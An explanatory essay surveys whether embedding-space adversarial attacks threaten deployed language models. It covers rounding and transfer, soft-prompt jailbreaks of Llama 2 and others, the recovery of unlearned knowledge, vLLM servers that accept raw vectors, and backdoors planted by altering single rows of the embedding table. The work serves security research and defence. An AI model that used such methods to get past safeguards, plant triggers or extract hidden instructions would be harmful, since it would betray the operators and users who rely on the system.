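Miyato and colleagues did not present their training method as a defence, reasoning that the perturbed vectors don't correspond to any words and that an attacker probably can't reach the embedding layer. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) report that most threat models for language models leave out embedding attacks for similar reasons. Commercial services usually accept only text, and a perturbation made for one model's embeddings doesn't directly transfer to another model.

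An attacker may be able to read a model's embeddings without being able to write to them on someone else's server, and the argument needs only the claim about writing. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. Users of the system submit strings.
2. A string can produce only vectors from the model's lookup table.
3. The perturbed vector is not in the table.
4. Rounding the perturbed vector to the nearest token usually loses its effect.
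5. Embedding spaces differ between models, so a vector found on one model doesn't work on another.

If users can submit only strings, and no string produces the perturbed vector, they cannot submit that vector. The premise about rounding rules out converting the vector into text that has the same effect, and the premise about transfer rules out finding the vector on one model and using it against another.

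Even if all five premises are true, they don't show that training on perturbed embeddings is useless as a defence, because the argument's conclusion is only about attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues trained models on embeddings that no typed text could produce, and the models became more resistant to text optimized with GCG.

### What typed text can reach

The premise that users submit only strings is false for someone who runs a private copy of a model, for servers that accept embeddings, and for models that also accept images. It is true for the website's review form, and the rest of the argument assumes a system like that.

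The premise about the lookup table is slightly too simple. BERT adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so "great" as the fourth word enters the network as a different vector from "great" as the ninth. Deeper in the network, the vector for "great" also depends on the words around it. An attacker can therefore shift the model's internal vectors by moving words in the typed text or changing their neighbours.

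But these shifts are still jumps between separate points. With 30,522 tokens and 512 positions, BERT has about 15.6 million sums of a token vector and a position vector. A gradient step in 768 dimensions will almost never end on one of these sums.

The argument shows only that the perturbed vector itself isn't text. Some text may well cause the same error, since five tokens from BERT's vocabulary allow about 2.6 × 10²² sequences, but the attacker would still have to find it.

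### A four-word example

Suppose a classifier takes one-word reviews and has a vocabulary of four words. Each word has an embedding of two numbers, *x* and *y*, and the classifier labels a review positive if *x* + *y* is greater than 2.

| Word | Embedding | Score | Label | Distance from "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | (2, 1) | 1 | Positive | 0 |
| decent | (1.8, 0.6) | 0.4 | Positive | 0.45 |
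| fine | (1.2, 1.4) | 0.6 | Positive | 0.89 |
| bad | (−1, −1) | −4 | Negative | 3.61 |

The score falls fastest when both numbers fall by the same amount. An attacker who can move "good" by a distance of 0.8 therefore subtracts 0.8/√2, or about 0.57, from each number. The result is about (1.43, 0.43), which scores −0.13, so the label changes to negative.

To use this on the website, the attacker has to type a word. The nearest one is "decent", at a distance of 0.40, but "decent" scores 0.4 and the label stays positive. "Bad" changes the label, but it also reverses the meaning, so the negative label is correct. The embedding attack succeeds even though this vocabulary contains no adversarial example.

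A larger vocabulary might contain a word that changes the label without reversing the meaning. Suppose it includes "enjoyable", with the embedding (0.9, 0.8). This word scores −0.3, so an attacker who types it gets a negative label for a word of praise. Rounding would not find it, because the perturbed vector is 0.65 from "enjoyable" and closer to "decent". A HotFlip-style ranking would put "enjoyable" second, after "bad", and an attacker who rejects words that reverse the meaning would choose it. The same gradient can therefore help an attacker find a text that works even when rounding fails.

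### Perturbations that point toward words

Some researchers have tried to make perturbed vectors correspond to words. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) restricts each perturbation to a weighted combination of directions toward other words in the vocabulary. If the vector for "good" shifts toward "decent", a person can then read the shift as a suggestion to replace the first word with the second.

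In *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, Barham and Feizi (2019) perturb embeddings only in directions toward nearby words. They also discard shifts below a certain length, so the perturbation changes only a few words in each text. This is closer to what an attacker could type than a small change to every word's embedding.

But a direction toward a word doesn't guarantee that the perturbed vector ends there, or that the word has the same effect. In the four-word example, a shift of 0.8 from "good" toward "decent" goes past "decent", which is only 0.45 away. It ends at about (1.64, 0.28), which scores −0.07. This changes the label to negative, but replacing "good" with "decent" would leave it positive. To guarantee text that an attacker could type, the search has to end exactly on a word's vector and check the label there, which makes it a text-level attack.

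### Rounding vectors that perform a task

Experiments can test the premise that rounding loses a vector's effect. Much of the evidence comes from continuous prompts, also called soft prompts, which developers use for harmless purposes. A continuous prompt is a sequence of vectors that the developer places before the input's embeddings. Training changes only these vectors, until the model performs a task such as sorting news by topic. Like adversarial perturbations, the vectors don't have to match any tokens.

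In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested how much the nearest tokens reveal about what such a prompt does. They trained continuous prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2 and penalized each prompt for moving away from the embeddings of a chosen text. The 62 chosen texts were unrelated to the five tasks and consisted of instructions for other tasks and random sentences from a large collection.

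The prompts performed the tasks almost as well as prompts trained without the penalty. For film reviews, average accuracy fell from 92.4 to 91.9 percent, and the rounded prompts had a word-overlap score of 98 percent with the chosen texts. One prompt sorted news items with 89.2 percent accuracy, although it rounded exactly to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another rounded to a line of code and rated film reviews on a five-step scale about as accurately as an unrestricted prompt. The prompts did no better when the chosen texts accurately described the tasks than when they were irrelevant.

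Khashabi and colleagues explain this partly by geometry. Rounding divides the embedding space into regions, one for each token, and every vector in a region rounds to the same token. Each region contains infinitely many vectors, and the network may treat them very differently. In the four-word example, "decent" and the perturbed version of "good" lie in the same region but get opposite labels. (Khashabi and colleagues round to the token with the largest dot product, which would turn the perturbed vector back into "good". This also undoes the attack.)

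The experiment shows that vectors with a strong effect can round to text unrelated to that effect. It doesn't show that this usually happens, because the researchers deliberately searched for such vectors. The result also depended on prompt length, since with only four tokens they couldn't keep the accuracy while closely matching the chosen text. A perturbation of one short review may therefore have less freedom than a prompt of 14 tokens or more.

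### Translating vectors into text

Rounding handles each vector separately, but a sequence of vectors may have a meaning that can't be read from any single one. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) uses the model itself to interpret the whole sequence. Its method, InSPEcT, runs the continuous prompt through the model and records the internal vectors at one layer. It then inserts these vectors into a second run, in which the model is writing task descriptions, and the model describes the task that the prompt performs.

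The descriptions were often accurate, especially for prompts that performed their task well. A prompt for film reviews could yield an instruction to classify a text's sentiment as positive or negative. But Ramati and colleagues don't offer the descriptions as replacements for the vectors, and they note that the descriptions don't necessarily make the model answer with the right labels.

In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a model to translate continuous prompts into text. They trained it on 539 tasks, each with a continuous prompt and a written instruction. To test it on new tasks, they generated ten translations of each continuous prompt and replaced the prompt with the translation that worked best on training examples.

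They scored the answers by their overlap with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The continuous prompts averaged about 0.7 and the translations 0.22, roughly 32 percent of the continuous prompts' score. InSPEcT's descriptions kept 13 percent. Some translations were wrong. For example, the vectors for rating film reviews on a five-point scale were translated as an instruction to sort texts into invitations, requests for retweets and other information.

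Bad translation probably explains only part of the loss. The human-written instructions also scored far below the vectors, at about 0.2 on the training tasks, and a quarter of the translations matched or beat the human-written instructions on new tasks. The vectors may have given the model information that the instructions leave out, such as the exact form of the answers.

These results partly contradict the premise, since readable text can preserve some of a vector's effect. But the translations keep the part a person could describe, which is the task. An adversarial perturbation of a film review has no such task. The attacker needs a text that triggers the same mistake, and an accurate description of the mistake wouldn't trigger it.

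### Vectors optimized to survive rounding

An attacker can also plan for the rounding from the start. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (Jacob Chacko, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) does this to test language models' safeguards. Its method adjusts vectors freely, as an embedding attack does, but adds a penalty for moving away from the average of all token embeddings. Most tokens lie near this average, so the penalty discourages vectors far from any token. The method then rounds each vector to the nearest token.

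The researchers compared this with GCG, which searches over tokens throughout, and with an earlier embedding attack that has no such penalty. They rounded the earlier attack's vectors in the same way. The table shows the share of 200 prohibited requests on which the resulting text succeeded, as judged by two models.

| Model | Earlier embedding attack, rounded | Regularized relaxation, rounded | GCG |
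|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6% | 38% | 13.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 19% | 63% | 25.5% |
| Falcon 7B | 19.5% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 67% | 49.5% |
| MPT 7B | 20.5% | 52% | 43% |

The results for the earlier attack support the premise. Schwinn and colleagues had found that unrounded vectors made the same Llama 2 model start to comply with every request in their test. Here, the attack succeeded 6 percent of the time after rounding. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different versions of the attack and different success criteria.

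The results for regularized relaxation show that the loss is avoidable. On all five models, the rounded text succeeded more often than text from GCG, which uses only real tokens throughout its search. However, every method ran for only 250 steps, and GCG might have improved with more.

The penalty contributes more to this success on Vicuna than on Llama 2. In a separate test on Vicuna, removing it reduced the success rate from 58.5 to 19.5 percent. On Llama 2, the rate fell only from 40.5 to 33 percent, still far above the earlier attack's 6 percent. Other parts of the procedure, such as how it adjusts the size of each step, must therefore matter too.

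These tests did not require the rounded text to make sense or preserve a meaning. An altered film review has to keep its original meaning, which leaves far fewer acceptable tokens around each vector. But the attack by Guo and colleagues succeeded under such a requirement by optimizing blends of real tokens and penalizing changes in meaning. The premise is therefore reliable only for vectors that an attacker optimizes without regard to tokens and then rounds. Relying on it as a defence would be unsafe, because an attacker can test every rounded text on a private copy of the model and submit only those that work.

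### Using the vector on another model

The premise about transfer matters when the attacker lacks the target's parameters and has to search on a substitute. A version of the four-word classifier shows how transfer can fail. Suppose a second classifier gives every word the same score as the first, but its embeddings are rotated by 90 degrees, so that (*x*, *y*) becomes (−*y*, *x*). "Good" is now (−1, 2), and the scoring rule becomes −*x* + *y* − 2, which again gives "good" a score of 1.

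A text attack works equally well on both classifiers because every word has the same score in both. The embedding attack that changed the first classifier's label subtracts 0.57 from each number. In the second classifier, this changes "good" to about (−1.57, 1.43), which still scores 1, so the label stays the same.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove a general version of this for a simplified network with a linear final step. If a random rotation separates the two models' internal vectors, the perturbation is as likely to help the second model as to harm it. The average size of its effect, as a fraction of the effect on the first model, is approximately

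√(2 / (π*H*))

where *H* is the number of entries in each vector. With BERT's 768, this is about 2.9 percent. Real models differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, so the formula explains why transfer tends to fail but doesn't predict a rate.

Their experiments agree with it. They optimized sequences of 80 free vectors to get past one language model's safeguards, then used the same vectors on other models with embeddings of the same length. The vectors mostly had no effect there. The attacks' results also varied a lot between runs on the original models, so the evidence is less precise.

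The premise fails for closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved it at several points, which gave 13 versions including the original. Vectors found on one version consistently worked on others, often as well as on the version they came from. The internal vectors of these versions pointed in nearly the same directions, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

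Many companies fine-tune open-weight models, so an attacker who identifies the original model might find a vector that also works on a company's private version. But the attacker could use the vector only if the company's server accepted vectors as input.

An attacker can also round the vector to text first and then transfer the text, in which case differences between embedding spaces don't prevent transfer. Text that Jacob Chacko and colleagues found on Llama 2 succeeded on 13 to 38.5 percent of requests against the four other models, though some of those requests may have succeeded without any attack. Text doesn't always transfer either. When Gupta and colleagues optimized text on pairs of models that accept both text and images, its success rate on other such models ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

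### What an embedding test proves about text

Suppose a company tests its classifier against embedding attacks without knowing whether they are realistic. Whether the result applies to text depends on which changes the test allows. If they include every edit a real attacker could make, a classifier that resists all of them is also safe against that attacker.

A test that allows any vector at certain positions covers every token the attacker could put there, because each token's embedding is a vector. A model that resists all such changes therefore resists every token substitution at those positions. The test must allow changes at all the positions at the same time, since a model that resists each single substitution may still fail when the attacker makes two.

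A model's failure on an embedding test doesn't prove that any text would fool it. In the four-word example, the classifier fails at a vector that no word produces, but no acceptable word changes its label.

A limit on the size of the perturbation also weakens the positive result. No shift of "good" shorter than about 0.71, the distance to the line where the score is zero, changes the classifier's label, so a tester who chose an ε of 0.4 would find no successful attack. But no other word lies within 0.4 of "good", since even "decent" is 0.45 away. If the vocabulary also included "enjoyable", the classifier would pass the test and still mislabel that word.

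| Changes the test allows at the chosen positions | If the model resists all of them | If at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Any vector | No token substitution there works | Nothing follows about text |
| A small ball that contains no other token | Nothing follows about token substitutions | Nothing follows about text |
| A ball that contains some other tokens | Substituting those tokens doesn't work | Nothing follows about text |
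| Every permitted word | No permitted substitution works | At least one permitted substitution works |

The second column requires proof that the model resists every allowed change, because a successful perturbation may exist even if a gradient search fails to find one.

Resistance to every vector is also not always desirable. A classifier that resisted every change to the one-word review "good" would have to label "bad" as positive. Such resistance makes more sense for a language model's safeguards, since adding text to a prohibited request should rarely make it acceptable. A model that refused the request whatever vectors followed it would also refuse it whatever text of the same length followed. Unlimited embedding attacks still worked on all the models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained, so none of them came close to this.

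Schwinn and colleagues recommend keeping the limits in a threat model as loose as possible, to get "the most accurate lower bound on robustness". Looser limits give a safer bound, but it may be far from the true value. A classifier might fail against every attack in an embedding test, while an attacker restricted to synonyms could fool it on half the reviews or on none. Schwinn and colleagues also advise stating whether an attack changes the text or the embeddings, which would at least keep readers from confusing the two results.

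A tester can match text more closely by choosing a region that fits the permitted words. In the four-word example, a ball around "good" needs a radius of 0.89 to include both "decent" and "fine", and it then also includes vectors that change the label. The triangle with the three words at its corners contains no such vectors, because every score inside it lies between 0.4 and 1. Proving that the label stays the same throughout the triangle would prove that swapping these words can't change it.

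Some defences work directly with a set of permitted words. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes SAFER, which certifies classifiers against word substitutions. SAFER builds its set of permitted replacements from synonyms and from the nearest neighbours in a separate collection of word vectors. Its guarantee covers text an attacker could type, but only if the substitutions come from that set.

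### Edits that shifted vectors cannot make

So far the comparison has covered only substitutions, which keep the number of tokens the same. Someone typing a review can also add or delete words, or misspell a word so that the tokenizer splits it differently. The usual embedding perturbations can't make these changes, although they allow others that nobody can type.

The review "This movie is great." becomes seven vectors, including the two boundary markers. If the attacker adds "really" before "great", the model receives eight. No shift of the original seven vectors, however large, can add an eighth, so even a model robust to all such shifts might fail on the longer review.

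A tester can add positions that the attacker may fill freely, as in the *SecPO* experiments, which inserted ten adjustable vectors. The test then covers insertions, but only at the places and up to the length that the tester chose.

Another option is to pad every text to a fixed length with blank tokens, so that an insertion becomes a series of replacements. With one blank after the film review, adding "really" changes four positions. "Really" replaces "great", "great" replaces the full stop, the full stop replaces the end marker, and the end marker replaces the blank. Each replacement swaps one token's whole embedding for another's. If the attacker adds a word at the start of a 200-word review, nearly every position changes.

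A reader sees one extra word in both cases. A small ε-ball excludes the edit because it limits the shift at each position, which is a poor measure of how much a reader would notice. This may be one reason Tamber and colleagues found that training on perturbed embeddings gave little protection against inserted sentences.

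## Attackers who can reach the embeddings

The argument that embedding perturbations are unrealistic assumes that users can submit only strings. Some attackers can do more than that.

| Attacker | What the attacker needs | Who is harmed | Easier options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone running an open-weight model | The model's parameters and a computer that can run it | People who receive what the model writes | Retrain the model, or download a version without safeguards |
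| A client of a server that accepts embeddings | Access to the server, and usually a copy of the model or a close relative | The operator, and anyone who relies on the output | Submit altered text |
| A supplier of model files | The original model and a place to publish an altered copy | People who download the copy, and their users | Retrain more of the model before publishing it |
| Someone who sends an image or recording | An ordinary upload form, and usually the parameters of the target or a close relative | The operator, or a user who shows the file to a model | Submit altered text, or put words in the image |

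### Running the model privately

*Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) argues that open-weight models make embedding attacks a real threat. Someone who wants a language model to write disinformation or phishing emails can run a capable open-weight model on consumer hardware instead of using a company's API. They can then alter the input embeddings directly instead of being limited to text.

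Someone who shifts the vector for "great" in a private copy of a website's sentiment classifier only gets a wrong label on their own screen, which harms nobody. With a language model, the attacker wants the output itself, and the harm falls on the people who receive the emails. NIST's taxonomy calls this goal misuse enablement, and a private copy is enough to achieve it.

The attack leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It adds a few adjustable vectors to the request's embeddings and uses gradients to find values that make the model comply. The researchers did not limit the vectors' size because they wanted to know the model's worst possible behaviour.

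When the researchers optimized vectors separately for each request, at least one attempt during the optimization succeeded on at least 99.4 percent of requests for each of the four models they tested. On Llama 2, counting only the first attempt that triggered the intended opening lowered the success rate from 100 to 68.5 percent. They judged success mainly by checking for refusal phrases and did not check whether the answers were correct.

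They then compared the attack with fine-tuning, which can also remove a model's safeguards. They optimized a single set of vectors on 130 requests and used it on about 390 others. The attack succeeded on 88.8 percent of these after 30 steps and 93.6 percent after 90. Fine-tuning Llama 2 for 50 steps gave 88.8 percent. The difference between the 90-step attack and fine-tuning is about 19 requests, and the comparison covers only one way of fine-tuning, so the two methods look about equally effective. The embedding attack's clearer advantage is that it used less memory.

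An attacker who can reach the embeddings may not need gradients. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding random noise to the embeddings can be enough to get past open-weight models' safeguards.

### Recovering facts from a model that should have forgotten them

Approximate unlearning methods try to remove information, such as private data or copyrighted text, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Schwinn and colleagues used embedding attacks to test whether the information was really gone.

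One of their targets was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the world of Harry Potter. The original Llama 2 correctly answered 19 of 55 questions about the books, and the altered version answered 2. Under the best embedding attack, it answered 17.

That nearly matches the original model, but the comparison favours the attack. The original model had one try at each question, while the attack counted as successful if any of many answers contained the right keyword. Asking the altered model each question 100 times, with settings that made its answers more varied, recovered 27.8 percent of the answers, compared with 30.9 percent for the embedding attack. An attacker who can ask repeatedly and control those settings could therefore get most of the same information without changing the embeddings. Combining the two methods recovered 38.2 percent.

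The second test used TOFU, a collection of facts about invented authors, which a model can know only if someone trains it on them. The researchers taught Llama 2 these facts and then applied two unlearning methods. They scored its answers from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the correct ones. Ordinary questions gave scores of 0.28 and 0.26, and embedding attacks raised the scores to between 0.49 and 0.54.

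Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, question whether such results show that a model has kept the knowledge it was meant to unlearn. They counted the free vectors needed to make a model produce a given fact from TOFU. Llama 2 needed an average of 3.07 vectors if it had never seen the facts, 2.95 if it had learned them, and between 3.06 and 3.40 if it had learned and then unlearned them. None of the differences was statistically significant. An auditor using this test would wrongly conclude that a model knew facts it had never seen.

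The same researchers made models produce random strings, which the models could not have memorized. One vector was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. A rough calculation shows that one vector has ample room to encode a 150-character string, which the model then only has to decode. The strings used 94 different characters, so 150 random characters contain about 983 bits. One of Llama 2's embeddings has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total.

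This objection applies most strongly when the attacker optimizes the vectors to produce the answer, which requires knowing it in advance. Schwinn and colleagues instead optimized for an agreeable opening without the answer, such as "Sure, the answer is", so the correct names and facts that followed are better evidence that the model still knew them. The increase in word overlap on TOFU is weaker evidence, because an answer in the right form can share words with the correct one and still get the facts wrong. Running the same attack on a model that had never learned about the invented authors would show how much of the increase came from form alone.

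### When the attacker could simply retrain the model

An attacker who has a model's parameters can change any of them or perturb the model's embeddings. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of attack in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B unlearn hazardous biology, then tried to restore the knowledge with five text attacks and six attacks that changed the model's internal vectors or parameters. One of the six perturbed the embeddings.

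The table gives scores on a multiple-choice test, where random guessing would score about 25 percent. It shows three of the unlearning methods.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After the best text attack | After the best attack on vectors or parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The original model scored 70 percent. Fine-tuning was especially effective at restoring the knowledge and never took more than 16 steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. TAR resisted better, but its model often struggled to write fluent text.

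These results support part of the objection. An attacker with the parameters can often restore a model's lost abilities quickly by retraining it, and the change is permanent. The attacker can also download a version that someone else has stripped of its safeguards. Che and colleagues included one such model, available on Hugging Face, in another experiment. If a developer protects an open-weight model only against shifted embeddings, the same attackers can still use these other methods.

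This attacker has even more power than the embedding attack requires, so the objection doesn't make the attack unrealistic. The embedding attack is one of several options that need few resources, and its main practical advantages are that it uses less memory than fine-tuning and leaves the model file unchanged.

Che and colleagues also give a reason to run embedding attacks on models that attackers can reach only through text. Across the 65 saved model versions they tested, those more vulnerable to embedding attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks, although a successful embedding attack doesn't prove that any text would work. Fine-tuning gave a more cautious estimate, doing at least as well as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 versions.

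The evidence for embedding attacks as a predictor is weaker than the 65 models suggest, because all of them came from Llama 3 8B and most were successive checkpoints from the same eight training runs. The correlations were also weaker when the researchers compared the results with a private text attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The clearest remaining correlations were for two methods that change the model's parameters.

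### Servers that accept vectors

Some widely available server software lets clients skip the tokenizer and the embedding table. vLLM is an open-source program for running language models on a server. Its documentation page *Prompt Embedding Inputs* describes an option that operators can turn on to let a client send a list of vectors in place of a prompt, or place vectors between pieces of text in a chat message.

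The option is off by default. The page warns that vectors of the wrong shape may crash the server, so operators should enable it only for trusted users. It doesn't mention vectors of the right shape that mislead the model.

The feature is off by default because of a software flaw. *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, a November 2025 entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, reports that a malformed set of vectors could corrupt the server's memory. This could crash vLLM and might let an attacker run code on the machine. According to *CVE-2025-62164*, an analysis by the security company Miggo, the developers first responded by turning the feature off by default, without adding the missing check. So some earlier versions accepted vectors even if the operator had never turned the feature on.

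GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), a security notice from January, called that fix insufficient because attackers could still crash servers that had the option turned on. Another GitLab notice describes a later flaw that let a request containing only vectors shut down servers running certain models. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-73557* reports that when vLLM processed several sets of vectors from a chat message at the same time, a malformed set could get past the check that the developers had since added. They fixed this in version 0.26.0.

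All these notices concern crashes, memory or code execution. vLLM's *Security*, the project's guide for operators, likewise limits how much memory a client's vectors may use, because a few hundred bytes can expand to hundreds of gigabytes. A server that fixes all these serious problems will still run a well-formed adversarial vector. There seems to be no public assessment of the option as a route for such vectors, and no public count of the servers that enable it, so it's unclear how many deployed systems this threat applies to.

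Limiting the option to trusted users also takes more than an API key, which works like a password for programs. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019* (2026), a notice about a related flaw, recommends requiring a key, but vLLM's own guide warns against relying on it alone, because the server offers the same functions at another address that doesn't require one. The guide advises operators to put a separate gateway in front of the server to block such addresses.

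By contrast, NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*, a guide to its NIM server software, calls vectors a "secure alternative" to text because the client can convert sensitive data into vectors before sending it. Another NVIDIA page, also titled *Prompt Embeddings*, makes the same claim for the company's Dynamo server software.

Plain embeddings give little privacy against the server's operator. Each one is a row of the model's embedding table, so the operator can find the matching row and read off the token. Even vectors from deeper in the network can reveal the text. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) describes how an attacker can train a model to reconstruct prompts from the vectors passed between computers that each run part of the language model. To gain real privacy, the client would have to disguise the vectors, but that would make it harder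 for the server to tell a disguised prompt from an attack.

Dynamo's front end checks only that the data has the right encoding and size. The example in its documentation sends ten vectors of random numbers, which almost certainly match no text. A text filter placed before the model would have no text to check. The operator could round each vector to its nearest token and filter the result, but Khashabi and colleagues found vectors that make a model perform one task while rounding to the description of another.

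A stricter server could reject every vector that isn't in the embedding table. This would stop embedding attacks, because clients could send only what they could have sent as tokens. It would also rule out some of the uses that NVIDIA advertises, such as vectors from a separate model built for a specialized field.

An attacker gains little from such a server if it runs an unmodified open-weight model and only sends the output back, because the attacker could run the same model at home. The attack matters more if the model has access to private data, or if other people rely on its output, as when a website uses it to decide which reviews to publish. Even if the company has fine-tuned the model and kept the result private, vectors optimized on the public original may still work. Gupta and colleagues found that vectors optimized on one version of a model worked on another.

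Such a client can usually submit text too, which needs no special option and works on many more servers. Sending vectors is most useful when text attacks fail or when the operator filters text but not vectors.

### An altered vector in a downloaded model

An attacker can also change the embedding table itself. The victim then types ordinary text, and the lookup returns a vector the attacker chose. A string can still produce only vectors from the table, but this restriction no longer protects the system.

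In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor in BERT-based classifiers, including classifiers of film reviews, by changing one word's embedding. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave only when a trigger appears. The researchers chose a rare word as the trigger and used gradients to find a vector for it that pushed any text containing the word toward one label. They then wrote this vector into the embedding table and left all the other parameters unchanged.

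A review without the trigger word gets exactly the same output as before, because the model never looks up the altered row. The attacker therefore doesn't need the classifier's training data. Someone who adds a backdoor by retraining the whole model needs suitable examples to keep it accurate on normal reviews, but the researchers could insert the trigger into unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. They also kept the new vector the same length as the old one to make it less conspicuous. They report that the backdoor almost never failed.

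*SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models* (Yang, Backes and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to language models. The attacker is a supplier who downloads an open-weight model, changes the vectors for one or a few tokens, and publishes the result under another name. Many people use unofficial copies of models because they are often compressed to run on cheaper computers or available without the original developer's permission. In March 2024, the original Llama 2 chat model had about 1.4 million downloads on Hugging Face, and a compressed version from a single user had about 248,000.

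In one test, the researchers optimized a trigger vector on only ten examples to make Vicuna 7B reply with a fixed sentence. When the trigger appeared, the model gave exactly that sentence in 999 of 1,000 cases. In another test, a trigger made Llama 2 answer 99 of 100 questions in the style of a pirate. The researchers also used triggers to get past safeguards and to make models reveal their operators' hidden instructions.

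The paper says that the model's weights remain unchanged, but the embedding table is itself part of what the model learned. In NIST's terms, the supplier has model control over the copy that the victim will run. The change is tiny, though. One row of Llama 2 7B's table has 4,096 numbers, or fewer than one in a million of the model's parameters. (Some models use the same table to read tokens and to choose them. In those models, changing a row can also slightly alter the output for text without the trigger.)

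The choice of trigger determines who sets off the backdoor. With a rare token, the supplier can control when this happens. For example, a spammer could publish a free spam filter and later put the trigger word in their own emails. Ordinary users would set off the backdoor without knowing if the trigger were a common token. In both cases, the backdoor harms the people who installed the model and those who rely on it.

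A supplier could also retrain the whole model, or hide malicious code in a file format that allows it. Changing one vector takes less data and computing power than retraining, and is harder to notice in normal use. But a victim who has the original file can easily find the changed row by comparing the two embedding tables. Compression makes this harder because it alters every number a little, though a row that changed much more than its neighbours would still look suspicious. Downloading models from their original developers avoids most of the risk.

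### Images and recordings

Many current language models accept images. An image encoder, a separate network, converts the picture into a series of vectors, and a further layer turns these into vectors of the same length as the model's token embeddings. The language model processes them alongside the vectors for the user's text. The image vectors do not have to match entries in a vocabulary, so small changes in the pixels can shift them by small amounts.

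Anyone who can upload a picture can therefore influence the vectors that enter the language model without a special server option, but can't choose them freely. A common design cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 squares and produces one vector for each. With 4,096 numbers per vector, the language model receives about a million numbers computed from only 150,528 pixel values, so most combinations of vectors correspond to no picture. The server may also resize or compress the image first, which can undo very small changes, much as normalization undoes some changes to text.

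*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), by Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, is an early study of such attacks. The researchers had the parameters of several open models that accept images, so they could compute gradients back to the pixels. According to Schwinn and colleagues' summary, these models were difficult to attack through text, but the part that processes images was vulnerable. An attacker who had the same parameters would need only an upload form to use an adversarial image on a deployed copy.

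To attack a closed model, the attacker has to use an open substitute to find the image. Two earlier studies had failed to transfer images that got past one model's safeguards to other models. In 2025, Gupta and colleagues found that such attacks can transfer when the two models' image vectors are arranged similarly, which is more likely if the closed model is a fine-tuned version of the open one.

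Recordings give an attacker a similar opportunity. Digital audio often has 16,000 values per second, so an attacker can adjust 160,000 numbers in a ten-second clip. But if a microphone has to pick up the sound in a room, echoes and background noise may spoil a carefully calculated change.

Some servers let clients bypass the encoder and the limits it imposes. vLLM can accept image, audio and video vectors directly, and its developers put image vectors behind a separate option when they restricted prompt vectors. With this option on, an attacker can send the desired image vectors without finding a picture that produces them.

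An attacker can supply an image to a model that someone else is using. For example, the attacker might post an altered picture on a website, and a visitor might ask an assistant to describe it. The visitor is then the victim, and the attacker needs no account with the assistant's provider. But the attacker could also write misleading instructions in the picture or in the text beside it, which requires no gradients and doesn't depend on how a particular model represents images.

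## What makes an adversary realistic for a deployed system

Most people who wanted to mislead an assistant that describes pictures would write a false caption in the picture rather than calculate changes to thousands of pixels. An attack is therefore realistic only if an attacker could carry it out and would have a reason to choose it over easier ones.

### Six tests of realism

Six questions help to show whether an attack that works in a laboratory also threatens a working system:

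- What can the attacker submit: text, images, vectors, or a file that someone else will open?
- What does the attacker know about the model and the software around it?
- How many attempts can the attacker make, and what does the system reveal after each one?
- Does the attack bring in more than it costs, and is there a cheaper way to get the same result?
- Will a person read the altered text, and what must that person believe?
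- What has to fail besides the model, such as account checks, rate limits or human moderators?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that every threat model should include the costs to both sides. An attack is likely if the attacker gains a lot at low cost. Whether to build a defence depends on how likely the attack is, how much damage it would do and how much the defence costs. They count working time and expertise as costs, whereas research papers usually count the number of queries instead.

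They also describe the defences around a deployed model, using Facebook's spam detection as an example. One layer detects automated activity, another looks for fake or stolen accounts, and a third looks for behaviour unlike that of ordinary users, such as acting too fast. Only a post that passes all three reaches the classifiers that examine its content. A spammer whose post disappears doesn't learn which layer caught it, and the same post may get a different response the next time. The layer that detects automation would probably stop a score-based attack that makes 600 queries in ten minutes.

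The table applies the six questions to typical cases of four attackers.

| | Spammer | Commenter evading moderation | Chatbot user | Someone who plants text for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Text, links and images in an email | A comment | Prompts, often with files or images | A web page, email or document that the agent opens |
| Knowledge | Guesses about the filter | Which earlier comments disappeared | Public documentation and other users' advice | Often which assistant the victim uses |
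| Attempts and feedback | Test messages to the spammer's own accounts | One decision per comment, sometimes delayed | Many, each with a full written reply | Many on the attacker's own account, few or none on the victim's |
| Cost and gain | Tiny gain per message, so the trick must work on a large scale | Little effort for a small personal gain | From idle curiosity to serious crime | Possibly a large gain from one success |
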